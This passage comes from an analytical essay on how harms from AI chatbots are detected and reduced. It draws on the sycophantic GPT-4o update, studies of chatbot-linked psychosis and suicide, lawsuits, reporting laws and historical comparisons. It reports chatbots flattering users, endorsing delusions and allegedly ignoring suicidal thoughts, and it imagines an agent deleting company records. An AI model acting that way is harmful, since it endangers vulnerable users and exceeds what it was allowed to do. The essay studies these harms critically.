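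Users soon complained online. By Sunday, April 27, about three days after the release began, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Within hours, late that night, it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The exposure was still large. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If all of them had the update for four days, the total was about 5.5 million user-years, equal to three quarters of all American use of Vioxx by David Graham's figures. This is an upper limit, since many weekly users open ChatGPT only once or twice.

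People noticed the flattery quickly because it was obvious and affected almost everyone. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also produced funny or alarming screenshots, which spread quickly. A fault that affected only a few users, or was dull to read about, could have lasted much longer.

### What the rollback left in place

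The rollback restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, which could also be sycophantic. Georgetown Law noted three months later that OpenAI had published only high-level descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged for an independent check. It also asked how OpenAI had told users that some replies they had received were potentially harmful. If the model had encouraged someone to stop taking their medication, they would not learn from the rollback that they should start again.

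OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, brought it back after users protested, and retired it permanently in February 2026. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) found about 8,500 Reddit posts from people grieving over the loss or alteration of an AI companion, with peaks in those two months. Some people wrote about the model as if bereaved, while others only missed its tone. Users' attachment to GPT-4o therefore delayed its withdrawal, and the withdrawal also caused some distress. Longer notice and a gradual retirement might have reduced that distress, but would also have prolonged exposure to the model.

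### First reports of delusions and suicide

In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, partly because the conversations seem realistic. He has since heard from many users and especially their relatives, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Their messages were in effect spontaneous reports, which went to him because no agency was collecting them.

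In March 2023, Belgian newspapers reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. In February 2024, a 14-year-old American boy died by suicide after using Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October. Williams and Scurrell (2026) write in *The Watchtower Imperative* that the chatbot cultivated dependency and ignored suicidal thoughts, but these are allegations. Character.AI agreed to settle with the family in January 2026, so no jury decided whether its chatbot had caused the death. The parents of a 16-year-old filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in August 2025.

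Although a lawsuit presents only one side, the October 2024 suit was enough to justify investigating whether companion chatbots contribute to self-harm. Detection therefore took about two years from the release of both Character.AI and ChatGPT. For delusions, detection came no later than May 2025, when OpenAI wrote that the flattering update raised concerns about mental health.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

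In October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress in a given week.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indications of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
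| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The percentages come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and some people belong in more than one row.

These numbers can't show that ChatGPT caused any of the distress, because many people would be planning suicide or experiencing psychosis without it. A US government survey found that about 1.4% of American adults made a suicide plan in 2023. If each person's planning lasted about five weeks, around 0.15% of adults would be planning suicide at some point in any given week, the same as OpenAI's figure. The share would be about 0.04% if planning lasted only a few days, and almost 0.4% if it lasted three months. ChatGPT's users also differ from American adults as a whole, and many people who are planning suicide never mention it to a chatbot. OpenAI's estimate is therefore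 compatible with ChatGPT causing many suicidal crises, causing none, or preventing some.

The estimates are also imprecise because the signs are so rare. Suppose 0.05% of users have psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's software detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.03% of everybody else. It will then flag about 0.07% of users, and three in seven of those flags will be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases.

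A better test would compare people who were randomly assigned different versions of the model. OpenAI already does this kind of assignment in its A/B tests, and it could count how many people in each group show signs of a crisis over the following months.

OpenAI also reported that a new version of GPT-5 gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that broke its guidelines for sensitive conversations. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about delusions and similar problems, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92%. Clinicians who compared the new version with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses, and they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Better responses probably help, but none of these figures measures whether fewer users were harmed.

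Outside tests have been less reassuring. According to The Washington Times (2026), psychiatrists gave ChatGPT 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make and 79 comparable statements from people without it. Every version they tested often responded inappropriately to the psychotic statements, and the free version did worst. The study appeared in March 2026, but journals take months to publish, so the psychiatrists may have tested versions from before OpenAI's October improvements.

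### Patients' records and families' accounts

Two groups of researchers have searched psychiatric records for patients whom chatbots may have harmed. In Denmark, Østergaard and a colleague searched more than ten million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. The notes covered nearly 54,000 patients whom one region's psychiatric services treated between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers found 38 patients, or about 1 in 1,400, whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse. The most common problems were delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

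The other study, from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, looked only for psychosis. Among 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, 28 had psychosis linked to chatbot use, or about 1 in 7,700 (Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026)). In 64% of these cases the chatbot worsened existing symptoms, and in 21% it was the subject of the delusions. It rarely set off new symptoms. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI without any evidence that they had used it, so a delusion about AI doesn't show that a chatbot contributed to it.

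Both studies probably undercount cases, because they include only those in which a clinician asked about chatbots and wrote down the answer. They also have no comparison group. Some of the 28 Vanderbilt patients would have become just as ill without a chatbot, as people with psychosis did when they had delusions about radio or television.

The Vanderbilt researchers noted that 24 of the 28 cases came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, and that this timing coincided with the model's sycophancy. ChatGPT's weekly users grew about eightfold between late 2023 and October 2025, so roughly nine tenths of all use during the study period came after the release. If cases had risen only in proportion to use, about 25 of the 28 would have come after it. The timing is therefore no evidence that GPT-4o was more dangerous than earlier models, but there are too few cases to rule that out.

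People who report harm describe more dramatic cases. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 accounts that a support group, the Human Line Project, had collected through an online form between August 2025 and February 2026. Clinicians judged that 102 of them described delusions, most often of grandeur, and that the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs in 50 of those. The most common theme was a belief that the AI was conscious. Many accounts mentioned isolation, broken relationships or job loss, and four described suicides.

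The clinicians suspected a new mental illness in 45% of the accounts, whereas at Vanderbilt the chatbot rarely set off new symptoms. The two findings could both be true if families who had never seen signs of illness before are more likely to blame the chatbot and seek a support group. The clinicians also often disagreed about which accounts described a new illness. Morrin and colleagues call their results preliminary signal detection and say they do not show what caused the harm or how common it is.

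In the accounts that gave a date, the trouble had mostly started between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues mention as possible reasons growing use, the flattering update and a feature introduced that April that let ChatGPT remember earlier conversations. Another possibility is that people mostly reported recent events when the form opened in August, and that those who fell ill in the winter had not yet reported it when collection ended.

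Case reports also tend to describe several causes. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the patient's doctors thought the chatbot had influenced the patient's behavior and engagement with treatment but was not the main cause of the psychosis. On the evidence so far, chatbots probably make some existing delusions worse. Nobody knows how often they cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

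### Trials of loneliness and dependence

Loneliness and dependence are common enough for researchers to study in ordinary trials. OpenAI and MIT randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. Participants used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and the researchers also varied whether the conversations were personal. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial couldn't show whether having one was better or worse than having none.

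*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who used a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks with people who played word games. The researchers found no significant difference in loneliness or social health between the groups. The chatbot group reported a stronger desire for social contact after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the third week.

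Another trial varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship with the user. People felt slightly better after talking to the more relationship-seeking versions, by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but this benefit shrank with repeated sessions, and these versions did not improve longer-term well-being (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025)). A product like this could therefore do well in a short A/B test without benefiting its users in the long term.

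Observational research on heavier users is more worrying. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and found that sustained use predicted lower well-being, apparently because users spent less time with other people. As with social media, some other factor could explain both the sustained use and the lower well-being.

The trials suggest that a few weeks of moderate use does the average adult little harm. They provide little evidence about years of use, children, or rare crises. If none of 981 people developed psychosis, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 327 by the rule of three, or about 2.4 million cases among 800 million users.

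### Changes for minors

Companies have restricted chatbots for children without waiting for this evidence. In October 2025 Character.AI announced it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI added parental controls and break reminders, and in August 2026 introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

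OpenAI says that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The average is a poor guide to how much the teenagers most at risk use it. If 95% of teenagers spent five minutes a day and the other 5% spent nearly three and a half hours, the average would still be 15 minutes.

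Character.AI announced bankruptcy in October 2026. A buyer won its platform at auction in December, subject to court approval, and the company says the service will continue. Bankruptcy usually makes people with claims compete with other creditors for what is left, so later plaintiffs may get little compensation while the product stays in use.

### Lawsuits by states and families

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and the Canadian province of British Columbia sued in September. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own states' courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states share the same outside lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages.

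The states allege that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe while knowing of dangers it had failed to fix. They say ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice, encouraged suicide and helped users plan violence. They also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter users and imitate human emotion to keep them using it, and that the company collected children's data without proper consent. OpenAI replied that it already has protections for children and keeps improving them, and that it wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company."

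The states relied mainly on consumer protection law, the approach that had led to Meta's settlement in August. Much of their case depends on whether OpenAI misled people about safety, so they may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular illness or death. They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless a company can show that the AI is aligned with human values (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)). This demand has little to do with the harms to users that dominate the complaints.

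Families and individuals have filed dozens of other suits, and a California court is handling many of them together. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more that October. One concerns a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. His family alleges that he killed himself after ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The other two plaintiffs, who are both recovering, allege that months of conversation made them psychotic. The cause matters much more in these cases, and the plaintiffs have the same problem as Vioxx patients, since a teenager with no known risk factors can also die by suicide without using a chatbot. But they have evidence that Vioxx patients lacked, because a transcript can show what ChatGPT said and how the user replied.

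Florida sued over ChatGPT three and a half years after its launch, whereas the states took 13 years to sue over Instagram. But ChatGPT had about a billion monthly users by then, so the faster response still came after it had spread widely. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models sometimes respond badly to people in distress, but it has not accepted that they have caused illness or death.

### What takes the place of pharmacovigilance

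No chatbot company has a duty to report suspected harms as broad as a drug company's, but several systems do part of the job.

| System | What triggers a report | Who sees it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company monitoring | software flags a conversation | the company | what happens to the user afterwards; dependence that looks like ordinary use |
| Incident databases | usually a news story | the public | harms that no journalist covers |
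| Individual reporting | a user or relative fills in a form | whoever runs the scheme | people who don't connect the harm with the chatbot |
| Analysis of public complaints | a post on social media | the researchers | people who don't post, or who are happy with a harmful chatbot |
| EU AI Act | a company connects its model with a death or other serious harm | the EU's AI Office | flattery or dependence without a known serious injury |
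| California's SB 53 | a catastrophe, or certain thefts or failures of control of a model | a state emergency agency | flattery, delusions, dependence and individual suicides |

Monitoring by AI companies covers far more chatbot use than any other method, and OpenAI used it to produce its October 2025 estimates. Dai and colleagues describe a different approach at Anthropic, where a system called Clio groups conversations by topic and can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for. But outsiders learn only what a company decides to publish, as with Meta's research on teenagers.

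The two best-known incident databases rely mainly on published accounts. The AI Incident Database holds more than 1,600 reports that people have submitted. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has used AI to catalogue over 17,000 incidents from the news in its own monitor. An entry can cover one person or thousands. The monitor's entry on the Danish records study, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), covers 38 patients. According to the entry's AI-written explanation, chatbot use "directly led to" worse illness and suicides, but a search of medical records without a comparison group can't establish that chatbots caused these harms.

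Williams and Scurrell cite a count of AI incidents that rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They call these figures severe underestimates, partly because California's SB 53 requires reports only of very serious events. The figures are surely too low, but SB 53 took effect only in 2026, so its high threshold can't explain the missing incidents. The increase also doesn't show that AI became more dangerous to each user, because the number of people using ChatGPT grew much faster than the number of incidents.

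Individual reporting would be the closest equivalent to the system that detected RotaShield's harm. Dai and colleagues propose a scheme in which people report bad experiences with a particular AI system and the operator combines the reports and acts on patterns. They know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use. The Human Line Project's form comes close, and it shows why relatives need to be able to report too. Someone who believes that ChatGPT has revealed a divine mission to them is unlikely to report that as a side effect. Accounts from relatives and friends mentioned a loss of insight more often than users' own accounts did, by 38 percentage points.

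Complaints on social media can reveal a problem sooner. Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, used AI to sort 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and it flagged 575,000 as being about harms from AI. They checked a sample of the flagged posts by hand and found that 30% were not about such harms, so the true number is probably nearer 400,000. About 14% of the flagged posts concerned psychological distress. Reactions to events such as GPT-4o's retirement were visible within days. But Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American, and widely discussed problems attract more posts.

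Dai and colleagues describe research showing that Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, and that anyone monitoring the posts could have noticed this almost immediately. Although the posts showed a change in use rather than harm, they could have prompted OpenAI to test how GPT-4o treated vulnerable people a year before the flattering update. OpenAI has said this was not a primary focus at the time.

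### Reporting duties in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to health. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets a deadline of 10 days for reporting deaths and 15 days for reporting serious harm to mental or physical health.

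The duty could therefore cover a suicide or a psychotic breakdown. But the company must first connect the event with its model, which is hard when the harm often has other causes. A company that sincerely doubts the connection can leave many cases unreported, and the public may never see those it does report. The duty took effect too late to cover the GPT-4o update, and the model's flattery alone would not have required a report.

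The Act contains another reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone the rules for these systems until at least December 2027. General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside this category.

In June 2025 a group commissioned by California's governor published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report recommended a system for reporting harms that appear after an AI model's release, and argued that existing regulators could deal with many of the problems the system revealed. The law that followed, SB 53, is much narrower. Since January 2026 it has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the appropriate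 authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident such as an attack with a biological weapon, so a thousand separate suicides over a year would not qualify.

Another Californian law, SB 243, deals directly with companion chatbots. From July 2027, their operators are due to report each year how often they have referred users to crisis services. This will be one of the first official counts related to self-harm and chatbots, but it will be hard to interpret, because referrals will rise if more users are suicidal or if chatbots get better at recognizing those who are.

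## Whether these cases are a better guide to AI than transport

Crash counts are useful because regulators also know how far people drove. For chatbots, only the companies have comparable figures on use. That is one reason to doubt that AI will follow the safety record of cars and aircraft, which became much safer as people learned from accidents.

### How transport became safer

In 1923, the first year with a mileage estimate, crashes killed 18.65 people for every 100 million miles Americans drove. By 2023 the rate was 1.38, according to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*. At the 1923 rate, about 606,000 people would have died in 2023 instead of 44,762. The government's count is lower because it includes only people who die within 30 days of a crash on a public road. By that count the rate was 1.10 in 2025, close to the record low of 1.08 in 2014, according to NHTSA's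 *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).

Flying became safer faster than driving did. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that a passenger's risk of death per boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, MIT News reports. That risk halved about every ten years, while the risk per mile on American roads took about 27 years to halve. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counts one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

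Several things made this learning possible. People notice a crash immediately and can usually tell which vehicle was involved. Governments count miles and flights, so they can tell whether travel is becoming more dangerous or just more common. Independent investigators look for the cause of an aircraft accident, and every airline can then fix the same fault. Air traffic also grows slowly enough for fixes to keep up. The number of flights rose by about 2% in 2025, while ChatGPT's weekly users once doubled in seven months.

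Even in aviation, learning from accidents takes effort. IATA found that governments completed only 63% of accident reports for 2019–2023 in line with their treaty obligations, and only 19% in Africa. In the countries with the worst safety records, passengers died at 36.5 times the rate of those in the safest countries.

Cars had a much worse start than these figures suggest. American registrations doubled about every three years between 1913 and 1927, and road deaths per person did not peak until 1937. Everybody could see the crashes, so people recognized and acknowledged the harm almost immediately, but reducing it took decades. Total deaths were still ten times higher in 2023 than in 1913 because people drove so much more.

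Cars also harmed people invisibly, through leaded gasoline, which went on sale in the United States in 1923. Lead from exhaust damages children's brains gradually, and the industry funded much of the early research. American regulators began phasing out leaded gasoline in the 1970s but did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996. Counting miles and investigating crashes did not reveal this harm. The type of harm therefore seems to matter more than the industry when choosing a reference class.

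### What AI shares with fast-spreading products

ChatGPT spread very fast, people need no license or training to use it, and many users are minors. Several suspected harms, such as depression and dependence, are also common among people who don't use chatbots, so a single case rarely shows that a chatbot was responsible.

AI companies also hold most of the evidence. Bommasani and colleagues describe "systemic opacity" in the industry, with outsiders lacking information about areas including tests before release and effects after it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that aviation law, by contrast, requires companies to report safety problems and authorities to share the reports. Aviation also has settled definitions. IATA's definition of an accident specifies the weight of the aircraft and the cost of the damage. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that organizations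 define, classify and report AI incidents inconsistently.

Companies' incentives differ too. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), aviation industry leaders supported the first American aircraft safety law, in 1926, because they thought flying could not succeed commercially without it. A crash can frighten passengers away from every airline. But if a chatbot makes some users dependent, they will use it more, and the company may see only the increase in use.

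Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier warned in an essay on Schneier on Security that people who think of an AI as a friend or therapist would find it hard to leave, even if the company treated them badly. The protests when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o suggest they were right about the attachment.

### Where the comparison with drugs and social media fails

A drug stays the same for as long as it is on sale, so evidence about it accumulates, but AI companies keep changing their models. If a company releases a new version every six months, a harm that takes two years to develop will appear in people who have used about four versions, and nobody will know which one caused it.

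Frequent changes matter less for harms that appear quickly. A billion people using a new version for one month amounts to 83 million user-years, about 11 times all American use of Vioxx. That is plenty of data to detect a sudden increase in some problem, provided somebody is counting cases.

*Certified Safe* (2024) argues for seriously considering requiring a regulator to approve the most advanced AI models, with the FDA as a precedent. But a drug trial tests one treatment for one condition. People use the same chatbot for homework, medical questions and companionship, and a good result for one use is little evidence about the others. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* adds that AI's abilities change quickly, and that people disagree more about what to measure in an AI system than in a medicine or an aircraft.

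It is also hard to write a rule that will still cover the right models a year later. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) examines SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have applied to models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Four months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that outscored the leading models of a few months earlier on one benchmark. By one estimate, training it took about 3% of the bill's computing threshold.

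AI companies can change a model for all their users within days, which makes a fast reduction possible but not necessarily likely. Meta could also have changed Instagram within days, yet almost five years passed between the leak of its research and its settlement with the states. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy, so withdrawing the model would be even harder than recalling the Rock 'n Play.

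American law may push AI companies to act sooner than social media companies did. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025) point out that most legal experts don't expect a chatbot's replies to get the legal protection that platforms have for users' posts. Carozza and Nossel sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions. The early lawsuits against OpenAI fit their argument. But liability also gives a company a reason not to admit harm or look for it. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal to address this by following aviation, where incident reporting is separate from deciding who is liable and independent bodies investigate.

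Some AI harms closely resemble transport accidents. A self-driving car may hit a pedestrian, or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) may delete a company's customer records. The damage is obvious, and logs will often show what the system did.

Self-driving cars also show that a government can create for AI the conditions for learning that exist in transport. California requires companies that test the cars on public roads to report collisions, and it records the miles driven. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) could therefore calculate incidents per mile in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They had no such measure of use for fraud involving deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, so they made a very rough estimate from how many people had bookmarked eight software projects on the website GitHub.

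### Was slow regulation the mistake?

Sanders and Schneier think the biggest mistake with social media was leaving it unregulated. They want governments to restrict some uses of AI, require companies to disclose more, limit advertising and enforce antitrust law. Their claim that "this time, we know it's all coming" is overconfident, because social media's harms can suggest what to look for in AI but can't show which harms will occur.

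Lindsey's history of steamboats suggests that passing a law early is not enough. In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, and about 150 people were killed or went missing. Seventy-three days later, Congress passed a law that required inspections but did not define what counted as safe. In July 1852 at least 70 people died in the wreck of the *Henry Clay*, which had two lifeboats for about 500 passengers. Within 33 days Congress passed a much more detailed law, but it left enforcement to local officials. In 1865 the *Sultana*, overloaded and with a badly repaired boiler, exploded and killed an estimated 1,700 people. Congress did not create a national inspection service until 1871.

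Congress twice responded to a visible disaster within weeks, but took 33 years to create a system that could enforce its rules consistently. This is some reason to doubt that a dramatic AI accident would bring quick and effective regulation.

Early drug regulation in the United States was similarly incomplete. A 1906 law banned false labels but let companies sell a drug without showing it was safe, and the government had to prove harm before it could act. Congress required evidence of safety only after an untested medicine killed over 100 people in 1937.

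Regulators can also overreact, as in Lindsey's example from transport. A British law of 1865 required a person with a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle, and limited speeds to two miles an hour in towns and four elsewhere. Parliament had in mind steam engines weighing up to 14 tons, but the law also covered the much lighter cars that inventors were building by the 1890s.

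Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, considers such overreaction typical. He argues that a new technology causes wonder and then fear, and that frightened lawmakers pass rules that entrench large companies and soon go out of date. His examples of unnecessary alarm include novels, comic books, radio and video games. He would mostly rely on existing law, under which people can already sue over fraud or injury.

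Dickinson is right that rules can favor large companies. Bluesky, a small social network, stopped operating in Mississippi rather than comply with a state law on checking users' ages. But lawsuits work best when the cause of an injury is clear. As the Vioxx cases showed, even if a product has harmed many people, it may be impossible to prove from statistics that it probably caused any one person's illness.

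ITIF points out that Congress still hasn't agreed on a general privacy law, and asks how it could have agreed on good rules for social media 20 years ago with much less information. This is a fair argument against detailed rules on how a new product should work, but a weaker one against requiring companies to report how much people use a product and what harms they find. Lawmakers could have agreed on that requirement without knowing which harms to expect, and it would have helped people detect the harms sooner.

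Early rules also don't necessarily stop an industry from growing. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted rules for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Local residents had insisted on going further than the federal government, yet the city became a center of biotechnology, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*. Cambridge had Harvard and MIT, though, so it might have succeeded under almost any rules.

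### The problem with studying only harmful products

Sanders and Schneier start from a technology they think did great harm, while Dickinson lists technologies that people feared for little reason. Neither selection can show how often a new technology turns out to be harmful.

Suppose that companies release 1,000 products, of which 500 spread fast and 500 spread slowly, and that 30 of the fast products and 10 of the slow ones do serious harm. Fast spread is then a warning sign, because 6% of the fast products are harmful compared with 2% of the slow ones, but most fast products do no serious harm. Someone who studies only the 40 harmful products will find that three quarters of them spread fast, and may wrongly conclude that a fast-spreading product is probably dangerous.

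The studies that followed every approved drug avoid this problem, but the rates they found, such as the roughly 4% of drugs that were eventually withdrawn, are only a rough starting point for AI. Companies test drugs before selling them, which removes some of the dangerous ones, but drugs are designed to alter the body, unlike most products.

AI's many uses also raise the chance of serious harm. If a chatbot has 20 uses, and each has an independent 4% chance of causing serious harm, there is a 56% chance that at least one of them does. It can therefore be reasonable to doubt each accusation against chatbots and still expect at least one to be right.

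Researchers have not found the harm that people feared from mobile phones. In January 1993 an American widower, David Reynard, said on national television that a mobile phone had caused his wife's fatal brain tumor. The fear was reasonable, since phones transmit radio waves next to the head and any resulting cancer could take decades to appear. Use soon spread to billions of people, including children, and phone companies held the best records of who made calls and for how long. Mobile phones therefore shared most of the features that make AI look like a fast-spreading, harmful product.

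The early evidence on mobile phones and cancer was confusing. In 2010 the Interphone study, which covered 13 countries, found about 40% more gliomas, a type of brain tumor, among the tenth of users who had spent the most time on calls. But it found about 19% fewer among regular users as a whole. Phones are unlikely to prevent tumors, so the study probably had some bias. For example, patients may have overestimated their past calls. In 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the radio waves phones emit as "possibly carcinogenic".

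In a 2024 review for the World Health Organization, Ken Karipidis and his colleagues estimated phone users' relative risk of glioma at 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.13). Mobile phones therefore probably don't cause brain cancer, though a small effect is hard to exclude. If 3 in 100,000 people develop a glioma each year, a relative risk of 1.13 would mean about 20,000 extra cases a year among 5 billion users.

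A forecaster in 1993 who compared mobile phones with a list of harmful products would probably have wrongly predicted that phones cause cancer. But the forecaster could have correctly inferred from the list that finding out could take decades, and it took about 31 years.

A strong public reaction is not good evidence of harm either. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists events that influenced policy on a technology for years, including the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which did too little harm to measure. Construction of new American nuclear plants then stopped for decades, although companies had been canceling plants before the accident. A forecaster who treats every restricted technology as harmful will overestimate the chance of harm.

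### Different cases for different questions

A forecaster can use more than one reference class for AI, because different past cases are informative about whether a harm exists, how long people will take to recognize it and how quickly they will reduce it.

A forecaster estimating whether a harm exists should start from the rate of harm in a complete group, such as all approved drugs, and then adjust for direct evidence. Suppose the starting estimate is 10%, and a new study's result is three times as likely if the harm is real as if it is not. The odds rise from 1 in 9 to 3 in 9, which is a probability of 25%. The history of Vioxx or leaded gasoline should hardly affect this estimate.

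That history becomes useful for estimating how long people will take to recognize a harm if it is real. The best comparisons are cases where the harm was about as common without the product as the suspected harm is without AI, took about as long to appear, and left evidence with similar people or organizations. For comparing how harms are reduced, the important features are whether the maker can change products already in use and whether it would lose money by doing so.

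| Possible harm from AI | Comparable cases for detection | Comparable cases for reduction |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a company's records | Galaxy Note 7 fires: under a month | Galaxy Note 7: most phones back within months |
| A chatbot makes delusions worse | RotaShield: 9 months; semaglutide and NAION: over 5 years | the flattering GPT-4o update: days, though the underlying model stayed in use much longer |
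| Years of use make teenagers lonelier | Facebook: 13 years; Instagram: 7 years | Instagram: at least 5 years after the leak |

One case provides a rough check on the second row. OpenAI raised concerns about mental health and its flattering update two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, a delay between those for RotaShield and semaglutide. But a single case is weak support for the method. The delays in the table are also probably too short, because the table includes only harms that people have already recognized.

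A forecaster can then combine the estimates. Suppose a chatbot has a steady 1 billion users, and there is a 10% chance that it seriously harms 1 in 10,000 of them each year. If it does, it harms 100,000 people a year until somebody reduces the harm.

| Time from release to reduction | People harmed if the harm is real | Expected number, given a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months, as for a visible accident with a quick fix | 50,000 | 5,000 |
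| 5 years and 4 months, as for Vioxx | 533,000 | 53,000 |
| 16 years, roughly as for Instagram | 1,600,000 | 160,000 |

The estimate of expected harm differs by a factor of 32 depending on the comparison used. Even someone who thinks a harm is unlikely may therefore want companies to look for it, if looking is cheap and the harm would otherwise stay hidden for years.

If a forecaster doesn't know which past cases a new harm resembles, they should calculate the result for each possibility and weight it by its probability. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the harm resembles a visible accident and a 30% chance that it resembles the harm from Instagram. The most likely delay in recognizing it is six months, but the average is about five years, and the slower possibility accounts for 93% of the expected harm.
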